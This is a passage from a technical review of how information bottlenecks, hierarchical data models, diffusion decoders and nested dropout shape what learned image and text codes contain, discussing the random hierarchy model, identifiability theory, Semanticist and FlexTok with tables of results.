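| DeVAE | 0.34 | 48.3 | 0.53 | 46.8 |
| DynamicVAE | 0.35 | 19.3 | 0.54 | 31.0 |
| β-TCVAE, weight 12 | 0.29 | 73.0 | 0.49 | 44.5 |
| β-VAE, β = 6 | 0.17 | 48.8 | 0.42 | 35.0 |

On dSprites, DeVAE doubled the β-VAE's MIG at about the same error. DynamicVAE matched DeVAE's MIG with less than half the error, so changing one β over time worked better than using two at once. Wu and colleagues object that loosening the bottleneck lets information about a factor spread to other latents. They show that DynamicVAE loses some of its structure late in training, though this barely lowers its final scores.

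An ablation on dSprites separates the effect of the β values from the effect of the link between spaces. Every version except the plain VAE had three spaces, with β set to 1, 10 and 40. The table gives the results for the first space.

| Link between the spaces | MIG | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain VAE, β = 1) | 0.19 | 23.5 |
| Separate encoders | 0.24 | 22.2 |
| Any linear map | 0.24 | 38.8 |
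| Rescaling only | 0.35 | 43.3 |

An arbitrary linear map between latent spaces can rotate the code, so the axes that suit the tightly constrained space may differ from those of the first space. Restricting the map to rescaling each axis raised the mutual information gap (MIG) from 0.24 to 0.35 with the same three values of β. As in Rolínek and colleagues' test of diagonal noise, a restriction on the architecture made the rate penalty act on particular axes.

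Detail was still lost even though the first space's β stayed at 1, and that space's error was nearly twice that of a plain VAE. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the properties that the spaces share. On 3D Shapes, adding a space with β = 40 to those with 1 and 10 raised the error from 41 to 56 but MIG only from 0.55 to 0.56. On dSprites, the traversals showed separate latents for horizontal and vertical position, but shape, size and rotation remained difficult.

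## Recovering a hierarchy that the data contain

A dSprites image has a shape, a size, a rotation and a position, and none of these is a part or a kind of another. A hierarchical model trained on such images therefore has no levels of abstraction to learn. For photographs, nobody knows the true hierarchy or whether there is one. If a model's layers don't run from abstract to concrete, the cause could be the model or the data. Synthetic data with a known hierarchy help distinguish these cases.

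### A grammar with known levels

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a simplified version of the grammars that linguists use for sentence structure. A class label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s symbols of the level below, and so on for L levels. Only the bottom level is visible. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol has m equally likely expansions, called synonyms. The rules are chosen at random and fixed before any data are generated. No two symbols share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole tree from the visible string.

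Here is an invented grammar with L = 2, v = 2, s = 3 and m = 2:

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Class A | aaa or bbb |
| Class B | abb or baa |
| a | 001 or 110 |
| b | 011 or 111 |

Class A might expand into aaa, and then into 001 110 001. Each class can produce 16 strings, so only 32 of the 512 binary strings of length nine occur. Specifying one of them takes 5 bits: one for the class, one for its expansion, and three for the choice of synonym in each triple.

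The rule density f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of possible s-symbol groups that the grammar allows. In the example it is 4/8, or 0.5. When f = 1, every string is equally likely, so the visible data contain no trace of the hierarchy. The smaller f is, the more structure there is to find in the data.

A rate limit alone would not make the code store the class in this grammar. Suppose the code can hold one bit per string and the decoder predicts each visible symbol separately. Storing the first visible symbol would lower the distortion, but storing the class would not, because each symbol's probability of being 1 is the same in both classes.

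### Noise as a limit on information

The noise in a diffusion model also limits information. The noisy image acts as the code, and the more noise it contains, the less it reveals about the original. If the mixture gives signal and noise weights of √α and √(1−α), a direction with variance λ in Gaussian data keeps

½ log₂(1 + λα/(1−α)) bits

At α = ½, the X-ray images from the linear example would keep 1.16 bits about exposure, 0.5 about patient size and 0.16 about the shadow. As in a linear VAE, more information is kept about larger variations, but here no direction loses all of its information. For text, the noise replaces random symbols with a blank mask, and the code consists of the symbols that remain.

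The encoder isn't trained to keep any particular feature, so what survives depends on how redundantly the data express each one. If a mask covers the last three symbols of the string 001 110 001, the class is still readable, because the first two triples both come from a, and only class A starts that way. But if the mask covers only the second symbol, the first triple could come from a or b, and the string fits both classes.

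In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024), the calculation covers deep trees with random rules. If the noisy data give the correct value of each symbol at one level a probability p, then on average the correct symbol one level up has probability

p′ = [p^s + f · (m−1)/(mv−1) · (1 − p^s)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)]

Here p^s is the probability that all s children are right. If any child is wrong, a fraction f of the wrong combinations are still grammatical, and a few of those happen to have the right parent. Dividing by the denominator rules out the ungrammatical combinations.

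When p is close to 1, each step up the tree multiplies the probability of error by about sf. If sf is above 1, errors grow, and in a deep tree even slight noise makes the class unrecoverable. If sf is below 1, errors can be corrected using neighbouring symbols, as long as p starts above a threshold. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, sf is 0.5 and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.29. The table shows how p changes up a ten-level tree from two starting values.

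| Level | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Visible symbols | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 10 (class) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A modest increase in noise reduces the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to 1/32, which is chance. This drop becomes sharper as the tree gets deeper, and Sclocchi and colleagues call it a phase transition. The probabilities of the visible symbols change smoothly because each symbol still has its own noisy evidence. In the right-hand column, the probability of the correct visible symbol is about eight times its chance level, even though the class can no longer be recovered better than chance.

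The class survives better than the details until the noise passes the threshold, above which the order reverses.

### What survives in photographs and text

Sclocchi and colleagues looked for the same reversal in photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They added a chosen amount of noise to each image, then removed it with a diffusion model that received no class label. With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. About halfway through the noise schedule, the class suddenly changed. Beyond that point, the new image often contained elements of the old one. For example, a butterfly had the leopard's colours and black spots, and a sofa's armrests had the shape of a car's headlights.

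To measure this, they passed 10,000 original images and their regenerated versions through a trained image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. Early layers respond to local features, and the last layer gives the class. Similarity fell sharply in the last layer but gradually in the early ones, and after the transition the early layers were the most similar. These measurements contradict Jonathan Ho and colleagues, who developed a widely used form of diffusion model and had observed that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features.

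As a control, Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the procedure on data with two Gaussian clusters and no hierarchy. Cluster membership also changed at a characteristic noise level, but similarity fell together in all layers and the order never reversed. The reversal is therefore much better evidence of a hierarchy than a sudden loss of class, which can occur without one.

These experiments give mixed support to the idea that a tight limit leaves only meaning. Moderate noise removes detail and keeps the class, much as the idea predicts, but heavier noise removes the class and keeps some of the spots. Even at moderate noise, the class survives because many parts of the image indicate it, and a colour cast from the camera could survive for the same reason.

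Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, tested another prediction, that the visible data should change in large blocks near the transition because a change in a deep hidden symbol alters all of its descendants. On Wikipedia text, light masking changed only isolated words. The correlated blocks grew to seven or eight tokens (words or word pieces) when masks covered about 60% of the text, and shrank with heavier masking. In ImageNet photographs, the blocks were largest at 60–70% of the noise schedule. In a Gaussian random field, which has spatial correlations but no hierarchy, the blocks kept growing until only noise remained.

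For the photographs, they measured changes using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so the test used features already connected to language. They consider their account complementary to a simpler one about pixels, in which noise erases fine spatial patterns before coarse ones. Theirs is meant to describe parts such as eyes and mouths.

The order in which levels of the hierarchy survive also depends on whether noise is added all at once or in small steps. Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, repeatedly masked and regenerated small parts of a string. Each parent has s children, and a change in any one of them forces the parent to change with probability f. Higher levels should therefore change more slowly than lower ones when sf is below 1, and faster when it is above 1. Masking more symbols per step can also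 reverse the order.

They found a similar pattern in English text, using the layers of a language model as stand-ins for levels of abstraction. With the smallest masks, deeper layers in the early-to-middle part of the network retained information about the original passage for longer, but with large masks they lost it sooner. Runs had to stop after a total of about 300 masked tokens because the generated text became incoherent.

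### Learning the levels from context

The calculations for the grammar assume that the rules are known. To discover the hidden symbols from data, a learner needs some sign of which visible groups are synonyms, and Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, get that sign from context. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each group of s symbols, estimate the distribution of a symbol in a nearby group.
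2. Cluster the groups whose distributions match.
3. Replace each group with its cluster label, and repeat the procedure on the string of labels.

In the small grammar, the second and third triples always have the same parent. When the second triple is 001 or 110, the last visible symbol is 1 half the time. When it is 011 or 111, the last visible symbol is always 1. Grouping triples by context therefore puts 001 with 110, although they differ in every position, and recovers the hidden symbols a and b.

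An autoencoder limited to one bit per triple would group them differently. To minimise squared error, it would pair 001 with 011 and 110 with 111, since each pair differs in only one position. Grouping by hidden symbol would double the error. Both codes use one bit, but only the one based on context recovers the hierarchy.

Korchinski and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about vm³ samples are enough to recover every hidden level below the class, however deep the hierarchy is. They assume that f is below 1, all allowed groups are about equally common, different hidden symbols have clearly different contexts, and the clustering method tolerates small errors.

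Predicting visible symbols takes far more samples, about vm^(L+1). Each rule between a hidden symbol and the prediction target averages over m synonyms, which weakens the correlation and multiplies the number of samples needed by m. Higher hidden symbols are further from the visible ones, but if the learner predicts its own labels at the current level instead, the distance stays the same at every step. With v = 32, m = 8 and L = 10, the formulas give about 16,000 samples for predicting labels and 275 billion for predicting visible symbols.

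A learner can also recover the levels from class labels, using about m^L samples. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn the grammar this way, one level at a time, without seeing the hidden symbols.

Korchinski and colleagues also trained data2vec, an existing method in which one network receives a partly masked input and predicts the internal activations of a slowly updated copy that receives the full input. On grammars with four levels, the number of samples data2vec needed grew roughly as m^2.8, close to the predicted m^3. For transformers of the same size trained to predict masked symbols, the number followed the much steeper formula. The explanation for data2vec is less secure than the clustering theorem because it assumes that the network learns any correlation strong enough to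 detect.

The clustering discards information, since merging m synonyms removes log₂ m bits per group, but the context determines which symbols to merge. In effect, this is the information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues with a neighbouring symbol as the named variable Y. Synonyms predict the same distribution of Y, so merging them causes no distortion. The data supply this target, so no labels are needed, but it is still a target other than the input itself.

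This method can recover every level except the class, because nothing outside the tree gives the class a context. In the example, a learner could find out that only aaa, bbb, abb and baa occur, but not that aaa and bbb belong to the same class. Learning the classes requires labels, though only about vm of them.

### When the hidden levels are identifiable

The random hierarchy model has discrete symbols and a fixed tree. Other researchers have studied when unlimited data would determine the hidden variables of more general hierarchies. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that even unlimited data cannot determine a flat set of independent continuous latents without further assumptions. Lingjing Kong and various co-authors have proposed assumptions about how the variables connect.

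*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covers continuous variables with nonlinear effects. In plain words, its main assumptions are:

- Each hidden variable has at least two children that no other variable influences directly.
- Two variables with a shared parent do not influence each other, directly or through others.
- The observed data determine every hidden variable and every source of noise exactly.
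- The effect of each hidden variable changes enough over its range.

The proof separates one observed variable from all the others. Any information it shares with them must come from its parents, so a model of the shared information recovers the parents. Repeating this step on the recovered variables reveals the hierarchy level by level. Each hidden variable is identified up to an invertible function. If a variable has several components, such as the two coordinates of a position, the function can mix them, so the result is weaker than disentanglement.

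The theory worked on simulated data and on two real datasets with a plausible hierarchy. In data from a personality test with about 19,500 responses per question, the method grouped questions about the same trait, though it left some out. For handwritten digits, the researchers created the hierarchy themselves by cropping each image in two ways and rotating each crop in two ways. The method paired the views that came from the same crop.

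Many named concepts, such as dog breeds, are discrete. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions for recovering them. Continuous properties such as size and lighting may also vary, but each combination of concepts must produce images that no other combination can. For any two concepts, each must affect some part of the image that the other doesn't, and higher-level concepts need enough children. On simulated data, the paper's method recovered most of the graph linking the concepts, scoring 0.93 to 0.98 out of 1, while an earlier method scored 0.63 to 0.69.

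Kong and colleagues also suggest that the noise level in a diffusion model corresponds to the level of a concept, with heavy noise leaving only high-level concepts. In one test, adding "dog" to the prompt worked only at the very start of generation, while "wide eyes" still worked a few steps later. This fits the results of Sclocchi and colleagues below the transition but not above it, where low-level features remain after the class is lost. Kong and colleagues note that their proofs do not guarantee anything about latent diffusion models.

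The most recent version, *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), offers a stronger guarantee, that each learned latent matches one true concept, but under stricter conditions. Images must come with text, which helps to identify the top level, and the connections between levels must be sparse enough for each concept to have a distinctive pattern. Concepts must also vary separately. If knights and horses always appeared together, the model would learn a single concept for both.

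To apply the theory, they trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The most active feature covered 53% of the image area on average at a high noise level and 27% at a low one. Turning it off changed the whole picture at high noise and small regions at low noise. This suggests an order from global to local, but a global feature, such as background colour, need not be abstract.

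Allowing only a few active features does limit information, so this is the closest any of these methods comes to a bottleneck. In an example with a cat's face, too many active features gave a tangled graph and too few left out much of the face. However, the proof limits the number of connections between concepts and does not address the number of bits.

All three theories assume that the data determine the hidden variables, and they require the recovered model to reproduce the data distribution. A tight rate limit makes both conditions harder to meet because it discards information that the proofs depend on.

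Exact identifiability may also be more than a user needs. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) show that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when a model also has to learn the distribution of its latents. But they find that the remaining ambiguity is small when there are many observed variables and need not prevent consistent estimates.

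### How well images and text fit

Images often violate the assumption that the data determine all the hidden variables. If a table hides the legs of a chair, no method can recover their shape from the picture. Lighting affects almost every pixel, so it is hard for any other property to be the only one that affects a part of the image. The 2024 theory avoids the lighting problem by treating lighting as a continuous property that need not be identified.

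A fixed tree also describes photographs only roughly, because the same object can appear at any position or size. Sclocchi and colleagues mention work in which images are described by wavelet coefficients, which record patterns at different scales, and the connections found do not form a tree. They think the choice of latent variables could explain this.

Text has a clearer hierarchy of words, phrases and sentences, but the same words can fit more than one tree. In "I saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" can describe either the man or the seeing. The random hierarchy model allows only one tree per string. Real sentences also vary in structure, and their rules can be recursive, as when one clause contains another. Korchinski and colleagues list variable trees, recursion and context-dependent rules as the main extensions their theory needs.

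The reversal and the blocks of correlated change are good evidence that images and text share some structure with these grammars. These results don't show that the hidden variables are ones people would name, because the experiments used the layers of trained networks in place of the variables. They also don't show that predicting latents would save as much data outside the grammar. Korchinski and colleagues suggest testing this by training data2vec and a next-token predictor with the same architecture on growing amounts of natural data. They expect a large difference between the two on small datasets and almost none on very large ones.

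## Ordered codes and diffusion decoders

In a hierarchical VAE, the designer chooses the number and size of the layers in advance. Nested dropout produces a finer ordering within a single code. During training, it cuts the code off at a random length, so the beginning of the code has to describe the image on its own. Recent image models combine this method with diffusion decoders, and their codes seem to run from the subject of an image to its details. But most of these models also learn from a pretrained vision model, so it is hard to attribute this ordering to the bottleneck alone.

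### Cutting the code at a random length

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, applied the method to autoencoders with K latents. At each training step they draw a length b at random, keep latents 1 to b and set the rest to zero. If p(b) is the probability of length b, and D_b is the reconstruction error from the first b latents, the loss is

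C = Σ p(b) · D_b = D_0 − Σ P(length ≥ b) · (D_{b−1} − D_b)

where both sums run over b from 1 to K, and D_0 is the error with no code at all. In the second form, each latent reduces the loss by the error it removes, multiplied by the chance that it survives the cut. The first latent always survives and later ones survive less often, so the loss is lowest when the earliest latents remove the most error.

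Suppose the X-ray images are encoded in three noise-free latents, and the decoder is equally likely to receive the first one, the first two or all three. Storing exposure, patient size and shadow in that order leaves squared errors of 1.25, 0.25 and 0, an average of 0.5. The reverse order leaves errors of 5, 4 and 0, an average of 3. An ordinary autoencoder with three latents reconstructs the images perfectly with either order, or with any invertible mixture of the three properties.

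Rippel and colleagues proved that, for linear decoders, every optimal code under nested dropout is also optimal for an ordinary autoencoder, so ordering the latents doesn't increase reconstruction error. If the latents' effects on the output must also be perpendicular and of equal length, the only optimal code consists of the principal components, sorted by variance. Nested dropout therefore fixes the axes of a code, much as diagonal encoder noise does in a VAE. It also ranks information by variance, as the linear Gaussian VAE does, so the faint shadow still comes last.

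Limiting the number of latents also limits the rate if the latents are discrete, but not if they are exact real numbers. For image search, Rippel and colleagues used binary latents, so the first b latents hold at most b bits. They compare this to a broadcast that reaches receivers with different bandwidths. If p(b) is the share of receivers that get only the first b bits, nested dropout minimises the average error across receivers. It thus applies a series of rate limits at once, whereas the capacity schedule of Burgess and colleagues applied them one after another.

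The late latents are hard to train because they are usually cut. In one experiment, Rippel and colleagues used a geometric distribution that placed the cut after the 50th latent in only about 0.5% of steps. To address this, they froze each latent once it had settled and then trained the later ones.

### Bottlenecks of every width

Ho, Zhao and Wandelt (2023) generalize nested dropout in *Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression*. Their loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors at every code length, with weights chosen by the designer. Drawing lengths at random with geometric weights gives the original nested dropout. In their tests, equal weights and an exact sum over all lengths compressed the data better than the original method at almost every length.

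The clearest example uses small images that contain two white disks. Each disk has a horizontal position, a vertical position and a radius, so six numbers describe an image. As the code grew, the disks appeared in the reconstructions one at a time, with the first complete at about three latents and the second at about six. With principal components, the whole image started blurred and gradually sharpened. The ordered code evidently separated the objects, although nobody had specified that the images contained objects. Pixel error could explain this, since fully describing one disk removes a lot of error, while half-describing both leaves two blurs.

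When Ho and colleagues used a mix of images containing one to four disks, the simpler images needed shorter codes. Some images with several disks also had short codes because the disks overlapped, so code length depended on what was visible rather than on the number of disks used to make the image.

They also report an ordering for photographs from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned images. Short codes preserved the types of object and the camera conditions, and longer ones added backgrounds, clothing and secondary objects. But this model compressed 768-number CLIP embeddings rather than pixels, and its loss was the squared error between embeddings. CLIP had already learned from captions which images belong together, so its embeddings probably vary most in directions that concern things people mention. A pretrained image generator then turned the compressed embeddings into pictures. The experiment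 shows that a bottleneck can order information by importance in a space that is already semantic.

### Which information helps a diffusion decoder

*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a decoder minimising squared pixel error tends to produce blurry averages. Giving it a longer code sharpens content and fine texture together, whereas a diffusion decoder can supply the texture on its own.

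*Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early model of this kind. Its encoder summarises an image in 512 numbers with no spatial layout, and a diffusion decoder uses them at every denoising step. The encoder and decoder learn together from the denoising error alone. After training, running the decoder's deterministic generation process backwards from an image gives the starting noise for that image. This noise acts as a second code for what the 512 numbers leave out, and the two codes together allow near-exact reconstruction.

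When Preechakul and colleagues kept the 512 numbers and drew new starting noise, the decoder produced the same person with small differences in hair, skin, eyes or mouth. Changing the 512 numbers produced a different person, with a different face shape and lighting. In an ordinary diffusion model, where the starting noise is the only code, moving from one image's noise to another's did not change the content smoothly. So a small code and a diffusion decoder can separate global properties from details without labels or a pretrained model, at least for faces.

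Strong decoders can also leave their codes unused, as the autoregressive decoder on MNIST did once β exceeded 1. Diffusion autoencoders have a small code, but their loss has no rate term, so training does not push the model to remove information from it. Preechakul and colleagues left out the usual VAE penalty to keep the code as expressive as possible.

For Gaussian data, a diffusion decoder would not change which direction comes first. Suppose the decoder predicts the noise in an X-ray image that mixes signal and noise equally. Without a code, the expected error along a direction with variance λ is λ/(1 + λ). A latent that gives the exact exposure reduces the error by 0.8, one for patient size by 0.5, and one for the shadow by 0.2. The corresponding reductions in pixel error are 4, 1 and 0.25. The gaps are smaller when predicting noise, but the order is the same at every noise level.

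For real images, which are not Gaussian, the same information can be more useful to one decoder than to the other. Suppose half the images show fine horizontal stripes and half show fine vertical ones, and the stripes can start anywhere. A bit that records their direction does not reduce squared pixel error, because the horizontal and vertical patterns each average to plain grey. But a diffusion decoder also receives a noisy version of the image, which contains faint traces of the stripes. The bit helps it distinguish stripes from noise, which lowers its loss.

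An animal's category may work in the same way, because it indicates what kind of fur or feathers to expect without fixing the position of each hair. Similarly, the class in the small grammar was useless to a decoder that predicted each visible symbol separately. This is a good reason to expect a diffusion decoder's code to contain more category information, though the benefit is small when the noisy image already reveals the category.

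*FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of changing the decoder. Its models encode each image as 256 tokens, each chosen from a fixed list of values. One decoder was trained to minimise squared error. The others used rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion that predicts the difference between the noise and the clean image. In the table, rFID and gFID are the Fréchet Inception Distances of reconstructed and newly generated images. DreamSim is a pretrained network's estimate of how different two images look to people. Lower is better in every column.

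| Tokens and decoder | Mean absolute error | DreamSim | rFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, squared error | 0.059 | 0.288 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Grid, rectified flow | 0.083 | 0.272 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| Sequence, rectified flow | 0.078 | 0.220 | 23.3 | 22.2 |

With the same grid of tokens, the flow decoder made images more realistic but less accurate pixel by pixel. Their resemblance to the originals, measured by DreamSim, improved by only about 6%. Replacing the grid with a sequence of tokens not tied to particular locations improved it by another 19%. These models had no nested dropout, so the table doesn't show how the decoder affects the order of information.

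### Semanticist

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, combined nested dropout with a diffusion decoder in a model called Semanticist. It works as follows:

1. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, receives the patches together with a sequence of extra "concept tokens". Each concept token can use information from all the patches and from earlier concept tokens, but not from later ones.
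2. The encoder outputs the concept tokens as the code. By default there are 256 of them, with 16 continuous numbers each.
3. During training, Semanticist picks a random position in the sequence and replaces every token from there on with a learned null token, which carries no information about the image. This begins after the first 50 of 400 passes through the data.
4. A diffusion decoder receives a noisy image and the remaining tokens and predicts the noise. To save computation, it works on the compressed output of a separate, frozen VAE instead of on pixels.
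5. The main loss is the squared error of the predicted noise. A further term compares the decoder's internal features with those of a pretrained vision model.

Semanticist limits the number of tokens but not their rate. The tokens are continuous, the encoder adds no noise to them, and the loss has no KL term. The results are therefore more direct evidence about limiting the size of a code than about limiting its rate as defined in a VAE.

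Wen and colleagues describe the code as provably similar to principal components. They argue that, in a fully trained model, the corrections that successive tokens make to the noise prediction are uncorrelated and explain less and less of the variance. We learn little about the code from the first property, because any code has it, however its tokens are arranged, when the decoder minimises squared error at every length. Such a decoder predicts an average given the tokens so far, and successive changes in these averages are uncorrelated. Nested dropout encourages the second property, and in the trained model the first tokens did remove most of the denoising error. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such an ordering need not separate meaning from low-level detail, which is why they chose a diffusion decoder.

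Wen and colleagues tested that choice by comparing the frequency spectra of reconstructions from codes of different lengths. A spectrum shows how much of an image's variation is in broad patterns and how much is in fine ones. TiTok, an earlier tokenizer with a deterministic decoder, needed between half and three quarters of its tokens before recognisable content appeared, and its spectrum moved towards the original image's at the same time. They call this "semantic-spectrum coupling". Semanticist's spectrum stayed close to the original's at every code length, while the content became more specific with longer codes.

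This shows that the decoder supplies fine texture when the tokens don't. It is weaker evidence of what the tokens contain, because a good diffusion model produces natural spectra even without a code. TiTok also had no nested dropout, so its decoder was never trained on shortened codes. The comparison therefore changes both the decoder and the training method.

Linear probes test the content of the tokens more directly. On ImageNet, a linear classifier using Semanticist's tokens reached up to 63.5% accuracy. Accuracy peaked with a few tokens and gradually fell as the probe received more. Wen and colleagues conclude that the first tokens hold the object category and that later details make the category harder for the probe to identify.

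The peak suggests that category information comes early. The code still contains this information when accuracy later declines, because the early tokens stay the same when more are added. A linear classifier can ignore the added tokens, so the decline must come from how the probe combines the tokens or from how well it learns to ignore the irrelevant ones. In another test, a pretrained CLIP model classified the reconstructed images instead of the tokens, and its accuracy rose with the number of tokens.

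Wen and colleagues also compared images reconstructed from only two tokens with images generated from captions. A language model described each original, and an image generator made a new picture from the description. Participants saw the pictures very briefly and chose the one closer to the original. They showed almost no preference, so two tokens preserved about as much of what people notice at a glance as a caption did.

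The larger of two decoders made reconstructions more realistic (rFID of 0.72 versus 0.78, where lower is better) but slightly less accurate at the pixel level (PSNR of 21.4 versus 21.6, where higher is better). The decoder evidently accounts for most of how real an image looks.

### FlexTok and its first token

FlexTok has a similar design but uses discrete tokens, which makes its rate easier to state. Each token takes one of 64,000 values, so it holds at most 16 bits, and the full code of 256 tokens holds at most 4,088. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes 10 bits, so a single token has room for the class of an ImageNet picture and for other information as well.

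The distribution of code lengths in training affects which part of the code works best. Bachmann and colleagues compared two distributions against a model that always used all 256 tokens. The table gives rFID.

| Code lengths in training | 4 tokens | 32 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | – | – | 3.3 |
| 1 to 256, equally likely | 20.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 … 256, equally likely | 10.4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |

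When code lengths are drawn from powers of two, a third of the training steps use four tokens or fewer, compared with 1.6% when every length is equally likely. This improves short codes but makes long ones worse, as the weights in the nested dropout loss would suggest. Unlike in the linear case, ordering the code has a drawback here. With either way of choosing lengths, reconstructions from 256 tokens are less realistic than those of the model that never shortens its code.

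With a one-token code, FlexTok produces a plausible picture that shares the general subject of the original. Different random seeds give different pictures, which become more alike as the code grows. When a separate model generated the tokens from a text prompt, "a red apple" needed between 4 and 16 tokens, while a prompt for graffiti of a rocket ship on a brick wall benefited from the full 256. For ImageNet classes, the match between the generated image and the requested class levelled off at about 32 tokens.

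*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) decodes several of the first token's 64,000 possible values, each with nine random seeds. The nine images for a given value usually belong to one broad category, such as plants, bags, food or furniture. This is a better test than looking at one reconstruction, because if the token recorded only the average colour, the nine images would share a colour but not a subject. The published examples are a small selection, though the project page for *FlexTok* (2025) lets visitors choose any first token and see nine images for it.

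Gao and colleagues also generated pictures from text without training a model to predict tokens. They tried candidate first tokens, decoded each one, kept those that a pretrained image–text model scored closest to the prompt, and extended them with further tokens. The search produced coherent pictures that fitted the prompt. It did not work with grid tokens, whose first element describes one corner of the image, or with unordered sequences. Short FlexTok codes therefore carry information useful for matching images to words. *VideoFlexTok* extends this kind of ordering to video.

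In contrast to Semanticist's results, linear-probe accuracy on FlexTok kept rising as Bachmann and colleagues included more tokens, up to 64.6% on ImageNet. They expected the increase because the longer code contains the shorter one.

In TiTok, by contrast, probe accuracy fell as the number of tokens rose. This is some of the better evidence that a tighter limit can make classes easier to read, because a smaller code would normally put a probe at a disadvantage. But the comparison is between separately trained models, since TiTok needs one for each code length, and its short codes are therefore not the beginnings of its long ones. FlexTok's probe accuracy was also well above TiTok's, even though it used a single model for all lengths.

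### Alignment with a pretrained vision model

Semanticist and FlexTok also get semantic information from representation alignment (REPA), a training loss that encourages features inside the decoder to match those of DINOv2. DINOv2 is a large vision model trained on images without labels, and its features separate object classes well. A small network maps the decoder's features into DINOv2's feature space, where the loss compares them. Semanticist applies REPA at the eighth layer of its decoder, and FlexTok at the first.

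The alignment also shapes the tokens. The decoder receives a noisy image and the tokens, but has to match features that DINOv2 computed from the clean image. When the noise is heavy, most of the missing information must come from the tokens, so training rewards the encoder for storing the information those features capture. With nested dropout, this pressure is strongest on the earliest tokens, because they have to support the match alone whenever training removes the others. In effect, DINOv2's features serve as the named variable Y in the information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues, since they give the model a second target, alongside reconstructing the image, that determines which properties matter.

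The same issue affects one of FlexTok's evaluations. Bachmann and colleagues used DINOv2, which had also guided training, to check whether generated images showed the requested class. The linear probes avoid this problem because they use ImageNet labels, but the probed tokens still came from models aligned with DINOv2.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of Semanticist without alignment, using 64 tokens of 64 numbers each. Its reconstructions from the full code were about as realistic as those of the aligned version. The aligned version did much better when only the first few tokens were used, and its sample images kept the meaning of the originals more faithfully. Alignment therefore made the most difference in the first few tokens, which are the ones that support the claim about semantics. Nested dropout and a diffusion decoder still produced a usable ordering without alignment, but the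 comparison used only realism scores and sample images and didn't include a probe for object class.

FlexTok's only test without alignment used unordered codes of 256 tokens. Adding alignment to the sequence model with a flow decoder lowered rFID from 23.3 to 6.0 and gFID from 22.2 to 7.4. DreamSim fell by 42%, far more than when rectified flow replaced squared error. Yet the flow loss did not fall any faster during training, so the two codes were about equally good by the measure the decoder was minimising. Bachmann and colleagues used alignment in all their later experiments, including every test of nested dropout, so FlexTok provides no evidence about ordered codes trained without it. Gao and colleagues' experiments with FlexTok's first token have the same limitation.

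Schenkel, Schürmann and Taş (2026), in *Patch-Derived or Register Tokens?*, trained ordered codes with and without alignment to DINOv2. Their decoder is deterministic, and its loss combines squared pixel error with a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss, which penalises unrealistic images. Each token takes one of 16,384 values, so it holds at most 14 bits. The table shows results for register tokens, which have no assigned location, as in FlexTok.

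| | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFID, without alignment | 223 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| rFID, with alignment | 212 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| PSNR, without alignment | 12.6 | 15.2 | 19.4 |
| PSNR, with alignment | 11.5 | 14.2 | 18.2 |

With four tokens, neither version produced realistic images. A FlexTok model that also had alignment and equally likely code lengths had an rFID of 20 with four tokens. The models differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that very short codes produce convincing images because of the flow decoder.

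Alignment reduced PSNR by about one decibel for most code lengths, which means roughly a quarter more squared pixel error. Schenkel and colleagues saw a reduction at every length they tested, and also for a second type of token that starts from a particular image patch. The limit on bits was the same with and without alignment, so alignment must have changed which information the code kept or how the decoder used it. However, alignment slightly improved pixel accuracy in FlexTok's unordered model.

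Schenkel and colleagues tested what individual tokens did by replacing them one at a time with a random value and measuring which pixels changed. Without alignment, most tokens affected one region of the image, even the register tokens, which could have represented anything. With alignment, many register tokens had a more diffuse influence. Part of this increase came from tokens that had almost no effect, since a faint change spread over the whole image also counts as diffuse.

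So nested dropout alone did not make most tokens describe the whole scene. Global tokens were more common with DINOv2, even though the images were the same size and the code lengths varied in the same way without it. A token that affects the whole image may still encode only its lighting, and Schenkel and colleagues did not test whether their tokens could predict object class.

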